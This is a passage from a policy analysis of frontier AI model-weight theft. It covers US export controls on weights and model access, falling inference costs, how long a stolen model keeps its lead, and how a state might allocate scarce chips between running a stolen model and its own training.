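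BIS also chose not to restrict much of inference. It added no restrictions on using models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Approved data centres could rent out chips for inference, although they couldn't knowingly support Chinese military or intelligence bodies. The rule might still have reduced China's supply indirectly, since Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies most often rented chips, were in the group of countries with limits.

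### What a licence can't prevent

Because thieves don't apply for export licences, the weight control could reduce theft only by changing what lawful holders did, such as where they stored weights, whom they hired and how they monitored their networks. It also gave cloud companies a reason to question their customers. BIS warned these companies that they could be responsible if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train a controlled model and the customer then exported the weights illegally.

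These duties mostly applied abroad. An American developer that keeps its weights in Virginia isn't exporting them, so storing them there wouldn't have triggered the security conditions. That is a large gap if the best models sit mainly in American data centres, where a foreign spy service would presumably look first. The rule was better suited to preventing the new risk of developers spreading copies of their weights around the world as they built data centres closer to foreign customers.

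### The threshold and the burden on allies

Critics point out that the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations doesn't count the computation a model uses when it answers. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using about 27 times as many tokens per task.

Better training methods are also a problem for the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, took about 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The rule would not have covered its weights even if DeepSeek had kept them closed, though the model is probably more capable than any on sale when BIS chose the threshold.

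BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. Training computation is still a useful measure, because Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at every inference budget. If a model depends on long reasoning, a thief needs more chips to run it, so chip controls partly make up for what the threshold misses. They don't help with a model like V4-Pro, which is capable and needs little computation to run.

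The burden on friendly countries was a more immediate problem. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India were outside the allied group, so their companies faced quotas and paperwork that French or Japanese companies didn't. Chip licence applications had to include a firm purchase order, and licences normally lasted a year. Approved companies had to report their chips every six months and stop depending on certain Chinese equipment.

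BIS could reply that small orders needed no licence, that governments could negotiate a higher limit and that anyone could still use American models through an API. It also had evidence that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Larger quotas for friendly countries would have let more chips into places where Chinese companies could rent them or smugglers could buy them.

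### Withdrawal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The rule remained on the books until the November 2026 rule on rented chips formally repealed it, so 4E091 no longer exists. By then, the Commerce Department had restricted two AI models without using 4E091.

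### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce didn't publish the letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. The paper calls this extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas the Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies from its control on model weights.

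Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company without such checks can obey an order like this only by cutting off all its users.

Press accounts differ on the reasons for the restrictions. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick didn't explain why they were necessary but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick pointed to the risk of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries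 such as China and Russia. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick cited this risk as a legal ground without giving evidence that these models posed it.

The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the full withdrawal to a letter of 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's assessment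 of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

### Controlling access and controlling weights

The June order covered remote use of models that stay on their developers' computers, which the Diffusion Rule had deliberately left unrestricted. These models run on the developer's chips, so customers can use them even if their own country is short of chips. Controls on chip sales therefore can't stop this use, and a government that wants to stop it has to restrict access to the models.

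Access is much easier to take back than weights. Anthropic cut off all its customers within hours, and a developer can also limit how fast a customer uses the model, refuse dangerous requests or record what the customer asks. None of this works on someone who has the weights. If a Chinese agency had already stolen Mythos 5, the June order wouldn't have affected its copies, and only the agency's supply of chips would have limited how many copies it could run.

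Restricting access makes distillation harder, but it affects far more people than a control on weights. A few companies hold the weights of leading models and store them in a limited number of places, while millions of people may use the models and can hide their identities with a false name or a stolen key.

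## Does the falling cost of running AI wear the limit away?

By several estimates, the price of getting an AI model to reach a given test score has recently fallen about tenfold a year. If the number of chips needed falls just as fast, a thief with 1,000 chips can do next year what takes 10,000 today, and export controls only delay the thief. But much of the fall comes from developers replacing old models with new ones that need less computation for the same work. A stolen model doesn't change, so the thief gets only part of the savings unless they also build a more efficient model.

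### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025, Epoch AI gathered token prices and models' scores on six tests. For each score, it found the cheapest model that reached it at each date and fitted a trend to the prices. These prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat that score at $0.12 per million tokens, about a three-hundredth of the price.

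Price per token can mislead, because a cheap model that writes ten times as much may cost just as much per answer as a more expensive one. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues included them and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their best estimate was 5.3-fold for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% range from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold for a set of competition mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified, they had too little data to establish that the cost fell at all.

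Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower partly because they counted tokens and partly because they studied a later period and many more models. Counting tokens may not explain much of the difference. When Epoch AI checked six of its own trends, the cost of running the test had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest gap was between a 200-fold fall and a 400-fold fall. But the check left out reasoning models, where the two measures would differ most.

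The newest estimate of this kind is between the other two. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) reports that the cost per question of achieving a fixed score fell 13-fold a year on five tests of mathematics, science and games. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop.

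The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster when the score is new. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost falls 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A thief who steals a frontier model therefore gets the kind of ability that is about to get cheaper fastest, at least for people who can switch to newer models.

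All these estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measured prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026, using test scores to compare models of equal ability. The price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall from January to July 2026. Some of the measured fall may not be real, because several tests show signs that developers trained newer models on the questions. Removing those tests made the fall much slower under two of Zhu's three methods.

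Zhu also followed individual models and found that their list prices fell only about 7% a year. New models accounted for the entire fall in the price of a given level of ability.

Zhu couldn't establish whether the price per completed task fell or rose. This isn't strong evidence against the other estimates, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. Zhu says the counts can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

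| Estimate | What it follows | How many times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | 50 (range 9 to 900) |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score, for the best-value models | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu, whole market | Price per token at equal ability | 1.7 |
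| Zhu, individual models | A model's own list price per token | 1.07 |

About 10-fold a year seems the most reasonable figure for someone who can choose the cheapest model for a task. The last row is a better guide for someone who has to keep using one model, but it probably understates how much less computing the model needs, because companies seldom change a model's list price even if it gets cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a closed model's token price changing.

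The best results have become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed almost no trend for flagship models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, cost about $285 to run with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. About half of the money spent on the test went on the third hour of work, which produced only 21% of the solutions.

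### Which savings a thief can capture

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in prices into the effects of better chips, better algorithms and stronger competition. They assume that open-weight models sell for close to what they cost to run, because any company can offer them. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value open-weight models became 4.6 times cheaper a year, while the figure for all best-value models was 5.3. Hardware prices fell 30% a year for the same performance, which makes computing 1.4 times cheaper. Dividing one figure by the other gives roughly

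$$5.3 \approx \underbrace{1.4}_{\text{chips}} \times \underbrace{3.2}_{\text{algorithms}} \times \underbrace{1.2}_{\text{competition}}$$

On the mathematics problems, the same division leaves a factor of 2.5 attributable to competition. This estimate is rough because open-weight and closed models also differ in other ways.

A thief pays only for the computing, so it avoids the developer's whole profit margin from the first day. Later price cuts that come out of that margin don't let the thief's chips do any more work. This distinction mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Semafor's *AI price war begins* puts the per-token price of Anthropic's Fable model at roughly 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4. Some of that difference is probably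 profit, so Fable might not need 50 times as many chips.

Prices can also fall because investors are covering a company's losses, as Nils Lehr points out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. That doesn't help someone who has to find the chips themselves.

Better chips help only if the thief can get them. A country that can't buy enough chips at any price gains little from a 30% fall in the price Americans pay, and the chips it already has don't get any faster. The faster chips improve, the more a thief loses by being unable to buy new ones, and new chips can be better by much more than the average improvement. In the coding-agent test described earlier, one chip in a GB300 rack served about 33 times as many agents as an H200.

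Better serving software can make a stolen model cheaper to run without changing the model. The gains can be large when the first version is poor, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hundredfold improvement in 26 days, but they can't continue at that pace. In February 2025, DeepSeek's chips were already processing input text at 22% of their maximum speed, so even perfect software could have made this step only about 4.5 times faster on the same chips.

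Epoch AI's price data give a rough idea of how much cheaper a fixed model can become. The price of Llama 2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from $0.35 to $0.22 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024. That is a 37% drop in about four months, faster than the 7% a year Zhu found for individual models. But companies were still learning to serve open-weight models, and some of the drop may have come from lower profits or cheaper chips.

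Lowering numerical precision also cuts the cost of running a stolen model, but this is mostly a one-off saving. If the developer already stores the weights at four bits, the thief has much less to gain, and going lower risks a larger loss of quality.

New models are the largest source of savings, and a thief can't get those savings from the stolen weights alone. The 3.2-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, all of which change the model. Developers make these improvements quickly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that today's budget models match the flagship models of three months earlier on most tests of agents and professional work.

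| Source of savings | What it does for someone running a stolen model |
|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | Nothing after the first day, when the thief avoids the whole margin |
| Better chips | Helps only if the thief can get them |
| Serving software | Helps until the chips are close to their limits |
| Lower precision | Helps once, if the developer hasn't already done it |
| Smaller or better-designed models | Requires distillation, the thief's own research or another theft |

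Distilling a stolen model into a smaller one is the most direct way for a thief to reduce the compute needed to run it, but a distilled model is more likely to fail on unfamiliar tasks. That may not matter for translating documents or writing routine code, but it might matter a great deal for a long attack on a defended network, which is bound to involve surprises.

China is also better at this kind of research than most possible thieves. DeepSeek didn't need to steal a model to build V4.1-Flash, which was designed to use less than half as much computation per written token as V3. So a given ability does become cheaper to run in China, but largely through models that Chinese companies design themselves. Once such a model matches the stolen one at a fraction of the cost, China has little reason to keep running the stolen one. The theft will have given China the ability earlier, but during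 the months when running it took the most chips.

### A use that needs 100,000 chips

Suppose a use needs 100,000 chips today. If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, it will need

$$\text{chips after } t \text{ years} = \frac{100{,}000}{g^{t}}$$

The table below applies this formula to slow, moderate and very fast falls in the cost of a fixed level of ability. Another row is for a stolen model that becomes only 1.5 times cheaper to run each year, a guess at what software improvements might provide on the same chips.

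| Annual fall in cost | Chips today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (guess for a stolen model) | 100,000 | 67,000 | 44,000 |
| 3-fold | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 50-fold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 40 |

If the cost of running AI falls 50-fold a year, a thief with 10,000 chips would have to wait about seven months for it to fall 10-fold. The wait would be a year if the cost falls 10-fold a year, and two years and one month if it falls 3-fold a year. A thief who kept using the unchanged stolen model would wait more than five and a half years. How quickly the limit wears away therefore depends more on whether the thief can move to new models than on which published estimate is right.

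The fall from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna was even faster than the 50-fold row, which makes that row less implausible than it looks. But that fall was in price, not in the number of chips needed, and it was measured on only one test. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* relays two cautions from the full Epoch AI report. Developers may tune their models to widely used tests, and they may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Both would make the price on a test fall faster than the computing needed for real work.

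Forty chips also could not run a very large stolen model, however good the software. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 63 H800s just to hold its weights at four bits, so a model that runs on 40 would have to be much smaller.

The example also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but users tend to give AI more to do as it gets cheaper. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of a process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, even with more efficient models. An economy could therefore be just as short of chips in 2028 as in 2026, even while getting much more work out of them.

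### The actors with the most chips gain too

The best-known answer to the objection comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which studied the cost of training models. That cost had also fallen quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of this kind of progress. The "access effect" lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" gives each actor better performance for the money it already spends. A small laboratory can now do what only the largest could do two years ago, but the largest can use the same improvements to do something new. The actors that spend the most on computing therefore keep reaching new abilities first, even as older abilities spread to others.

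The lead can grow if large developers increase their spending faster than others or keep their methods secret. It can also shrink, especially when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so having more computing power than a rival no longer helps much with that task.

The evidence supports applying this argument to inference, though doing so takes an extra step. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models do better when users spend more on running them, while any given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper. On the mathematics problems, Gundlach and colleagues found that a budget of $0.10 bought about the same performance as $1.00 had three months earlier. Someone with a tenth of the money for each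 run was therefore only about three months behind. Spending mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held spending constant.

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep their lead because they can afford to train better models. Theft weakens this part of the argument, since a thief gets such a model without training it. The victim's remaining advantages are that it can run more copies and use more computation on each task.

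### Relative advantage and absolute harm

Efficiency improvements that both sides can use leave the ratio between their fleets unchanged. If each chip runs *e* copies, then

$$\frac{\text{victim's copies}}{\text{thief's copies}} = \frac{e \times \text{victim's chips}}{e \times \text{thief's chips}} = \frac{\text{victim's chips}}{\text{thief's chips}}$$

By the earlier estimates, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China can use. If both countries can run ten times as many copies per chip next year, the ratio will still be five to one. If American models become three times cheaper to run while the stolen one becomes only 1.5 times cheaper, the American advantage will double to about ten to one on work that both can do.

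The limit still protects the victim where results depend on relative computing power, because falling costs help both sides. A Chinese company selling access to a stolen model still has to compete with American companies that can serve more customers or offer longer reasoning at the same price. A laboratory with a fifth of its rival's computing power still runs fewer experiments, even if both run ten times as many as before. An army may gain little from running twice as many copies of a model if its opponent also doubles its number.

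But some harms depend only on whether the thief can do a particular thing. In the earlier example, an intelligence agency needed about 24,000 H800s to read a billion intercepted messages a day with a very large closed model. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it would need only about 2,400 to do the same work. American companies could also read ten times as many messages, but that would not help the people whose messages the agency reads. The agency has reached what Pilz and colleagues would call a ceiling, where extra performance adds little and having fewer chips than a rival hardly matters.

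For a fixed amount of work like this, the export controls delay China. The earlier estimates suggest that they leave it with roughly 30% to 60% of the chips it would otherwise have had. If China's cost of running AI fell 10-fold each year, it would make up the difference in about three to six months. At 3-fold, it would take about six to thirteen months, and with a stolen model that became only 1.5 times cheaper to run each year, it would take 15 months to three years. These delays could be longer if demand for the chips China has grows in the meantime.

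A limit on chips doesn't delay a state whose espionage or hacking needs only 160 of them, so the falling cost mainly makes this work possible for smaller groups. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, work that takes 160 chips today would take 16 next year and one or two the year after, though only with a newer and much smaller model. Phi 4, for example, beats GPT-4's original score on GPQA Diamond with only 14 billion parameters. At four bits, its weights take up about 7 GB and fit on an ordinary gaming card. No practical export control could stop a criminal group from using a model that runs on such a card.

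Defenders can sometimes raise how capable an attacker's model must be. If they use newer models to find and fix enough software flaws, a model that could break into a system in 2026 may fail in 2028, even though it costs far less to run. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so even defenders with a better model might not have a defence in time. People would still need vaccines, protective equipment and hospital beds against a dangerous pathogen, and these don't get cheaper as fast as tokens do.

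## Is a stolen model out of date before the chips to run it are in place?

If a thief has to build a fleet of chips from nothing, the stolen model may well be out of date by the time the chips are ready. A thief who already has a fleet can probably get the model running within weeks and keep most of the model's advantage. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own soil, so the speed at which models go out of date gives little protection against theft by China.

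### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The world's best AI model seldom stays on top for long. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the top model changed 17 times, and Epoch AI found that the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. This count includes improvements within the margin of error and changes between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini.

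A thief has roughly seven weeks before somebody releases a better model. But the better model will usually be American and closed, so the thief can't run it without stealing again. For a Chinese agency, the stolen model is out of date only when the agency can get an equally good one without theft, which takes much longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

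These figures look backwards, at how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A thief needs to know how long the followers will take to reach the stolen model, which can be longer. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the difference and estimates how fast individual companies are improving. Dividing the gap by that speed gives

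$$\text{months of advantage} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in ECI points}}{\text{points the followers gain per year}}$$

The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points. scaling01 estimates that models from two leading Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, improve by 13.8 and 16.2 points a year, respectively. At that pace, closing the gap would take six to seven months, not four. An unusually strong model would stay ahead for longer. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 release, with a range of about nine to 14 months.

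The value of a stolen model also depends on when it is stolen and how long the copying takes. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, so a thief who took it then would have gained six more weeks. If a limit on outgoing data like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule stretched the copying to six months, a six-month advantage would be gone by the end. Such limits can reduce what a theft is worth even if they don't prevent it.

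### Why estimates run from two months to nine

Estimates of the lag depend most on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. The models look similar on well-known tests such as GPQA Diamond, where V4-Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

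CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek couldn't have trained its model on the private tests, so eight months is probably the better estimate of the gap in general ability. But in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant gap, whereas CAISI's shows a growing one.

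The gap also depends on the type of work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the model four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on attacking a whole network. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

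Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July 2026, shows how much the choice of index matters. By scaling01's calculations, it was about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis' index but about five months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58% of the first index, and Kimi K3 is especially good at coding. It did much worse at hacking, where Chris McGuire, in an interview published by CFR, took a joint British and American assessment to mean that it was about six months behind.

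| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with American models | 2 |
| CAISI | The same model, on CAISI's tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and on hacking | 6 and 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on two indexes | 1.5 and 5 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, 2026 average | 4 |

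The gap between Chinese and US models is smallest just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Ahmed was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) of a gap of up to nine months caused by export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

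Some of the smallest reported gaps are differences in test scores rather than in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test, which doesn't show how many months of work separate the models. A gap measured in months can also mislead. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was six months behind but adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that each contains more progress than before.

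### How long it takes to get a fleet

Buying the chips can take most of a year. Ten months after the United States relaxed its rules on H200 sales, several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 of the chips each, though much of that delay was Beijing's choice. If the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong were still there, China could move them to the mainland far sooner than it could buy new ones.

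The chips also need a building and electricity. The fastest well-known case is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Nvidia said that year that the project took 122 days, while systems of that size typically take many months to years. Only 19 of those days fell between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. xAI used an existing factory building and brought in gas generators, so it didn't have to wait for a new building or a full grid connection. It could also buy chips directly from Nvidia, which a Chinese builder can't count on.

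Renting is faster, because someone else has already built the data centre. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to use about 300 rented servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases that each held 15 hard drives. Moving a stolen model would be easier, since a one-terabyte model fits on one drive. But if each server had eight chips, the engineers were renting about 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

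Switching existing chips to a new model takes days or weeks. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI loaded it on rented H200s and B200s, checked that it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, ran its own tests and published the results on 1 May. CAISI also downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on three types of Nvidia chip. Its report is dated 22 days after that model's release.

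A thief would probably need longer than CAISI did, because CAISI had the developers' recommended settings and was running tests, not serving many users. Like CAISI, a thief could check the model against its published scores, but might have to work out the settings and write the serving software. V4-Pro's performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days, which suggests that a month is a reasonable guess for getting an unfamiliar model to run fairly well on Nvidia chips, provided its design isn't too unusual. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, since their software is different and the thief might have to convert the model first.

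### Two timelines for a six-month advantage

Suppose a thief steals a model on 1 January and its own country's models will match it on 1 July.

If the thief has no chips, it starts building a fleet at once. Even if the thief matches the Colossus record, the fleet isn't ready until early May. The thief has had four months to prepare the software on a few test machines, so it can use the whole fleet immediately. The stolen model remains better than the thief's own for about two more months. If the build takes a year, the fleet is ready six months after the stolen model has lost its advantage.

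If the thief already has a fleet of chips, it can load the model in the first week of January and spend the rest of the month improving the software. For the next five months, the stolen model runs well and is better than anything else the thief has. ChinaTalk estimates that China had roughly 431,000 H100-equivalents assigned to inference around the start of 2026. At the earlier guess of 4 to 38 copies per chip, these could run between 1.7 million and 16 million copies of a large closed model if they did no other work.

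The table gives the share of the advantage that is left when the fleet starts work, counting a month as 30 days.

| Time until the fleet is running | 2-month advantage | 6-month advantage | 9-month advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 month | 50% | 83% | 89% |
| 122 days | 0% | 32% | 55% |
| 1 year | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures treat every day of the advantage as equally valuable, which is generous to the slow builder. The stolen model's margin is widest on the day of the theft and shrinks as the thief's own models improve. If the margin shrinks at a steady rate, and the benefit is proportional to the margin, the share of the total benefit left after a delay of *t* months out of *A* is

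$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{A}\right)^2$$

With a six-month advantage, a thief who takes a month to switch over still gets 69% of the benefit, while one who takes 122 days to build gets only 10%. In reality, new models arrive in jumps, so the advantage might stay large for months and then disappear in a day.

The claim that a stolen model goes out of date before it can be used is therefore strong when the thief is a country or company that has few chips and wants to run the model on a large scale. It is much weaker when the thief is China, and it fails for uses that need only a few hundred chips, because a spy agency can find those in a week.

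China could also switch part of its existing fleet to the stolen model in January and add chips as they arrive. The new chips would come too late for the stolen model, but the larger fleet could run whatever model is best by then.

### Stealing again

A thief can replace an outdated model by stealing a newer one. Suppose each theft gives an advantage of *A* months, switching takes *s* months, and the thief steals a new model every *P* months, where *P* is at least as long as *A*. The share of time in which it has a better model running is

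$$\frac{A - s}{P}$$

If a stolen model's advantage lasts six months and switching to it takes one month, a thief that steals once a year has a better model 42% of the time, rising to 83% if it steals twice a year. A thief that has to build a fleet for the first model also benefits from stealing again, because it can reuse the fleet for the second. The serving software may need only small changes if the victim's new model resembles the old one.

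No theft of a closed frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so it is unknown how easily a thief could repeat one. A victim that discovers the first theft will presumably close the way in. Some Chinese companies have at least been persistent in distilling models. 80,000 Hours relays Anthropic's claim that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. But sending a model questions through its normal interface is far easier to repeat than breaking into the machines that hold its weights.

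### Dangerous abilities don't expire

A model that can break into a company's network can still do so after a better model appears, until defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. Defenders lose this time against an attacker who steals a closed model.

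Kimi K3 gives an idea of how long this head start can last. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 captured AISI's 32-step simulated network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten in April. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview's release. By then, anyone with enough chips could have had some of the ability that a thief would have gained by stealing Mythos Preview.

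The stolen model would still have been far ahead on harder work. In 41 tests that involved attacking a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of them on average.

Defences improve while a thief gets a stolen model working, but the slow repairs after Mythos Preview's release suggest that a thief who needed a month would still have found many unrepaired flaws.

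### If the leading developers slow down

A stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer if developers slowed down, as several American developers did in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its own for several weeks. scaling01 also suspects that both companies held back their most capable models in July because of legal uncertainty. If the two-week pause delayed OpenAI's next model by two weeks, it would add little to a six-month advantage but would lengthen a seven-week lead by more than a quarter.

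A slowdown has less effect on how long the stolen model beats the thief's own models, because Chinese developers will match it at about the same time as before if they carry on at full speed. But they rely partly on distilling American models. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's lack of computing power alone should put it 13 months behind, twice the six-and-a-half-month gap that 80,000 Hours gives. If American companies release nothing new to distil, Chinese models may also improve more slowly, and the stolen model would stay ahead for longer.

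The same is true of measures that hold back Chinese developers directly. A successful crackdown on distillation, or tighter chip controls, would make it harder for China to match an American model on its own. Any model it stole would then stay useful for longer, which would give China a stronger reason to steal one and more time to find the chips to run it.

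## How would a state divide scarce chips between a stolen model and its own training?

A state that steals an AI model can use its chips to run that model or to develop the next one. It can get much of the benefit of the theft by replacing a weaker model on chips that already serve users, which reduces the conflict between the two uses. But a better model also makes each chip more valuable to the state, so export controls deprive it of more than before and give it a stronger reason to evade them.

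### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a state has *C* chips. It uses *S* of them for serving, which means running a model for anyone who needs work done today, and *D* for development, which covers both training and the experiments that come before it. If returns diminish in both uses, a simple formula for the total value is

$$V = q\sqrt{S} + d\sqrt{D}, \qquad S + D = C$$

Here *q* is how useful the current model is and *d* is how much the state values progress towards the next one. The state gets the most value when the last chip is worth the same in each use, since moving it would then gain nothing. That happens when

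$$\frac{S}{D} = \left(\frac{q}{d}\right)^2$$

The table below uses invented numbers for a state with 100,000 chips that values serving and development equally before a theft. The stolen model is 1.5 times as useful as the state's own.

| Situation | Chips for serving | Chips for development | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| After the theft, same division | 50,000 | 50,000 | 125 |
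| After the theft, best division | 69,000 | 31,000 | 127 |

The theft adds 25 points of value even if the state moves no chips. Moving 19,000 chips from development to serving adds only about two more points.

The theft might also change the value of development. If the stolen model speeds up the state's own research by half, *d* rises as much as *q* and the best split is still half and half. If the state expects to steal the next model too, it has less reason to build its own, and halving *d* would raise the best share for serving to 90%.

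### Replacing a model on chips already in use

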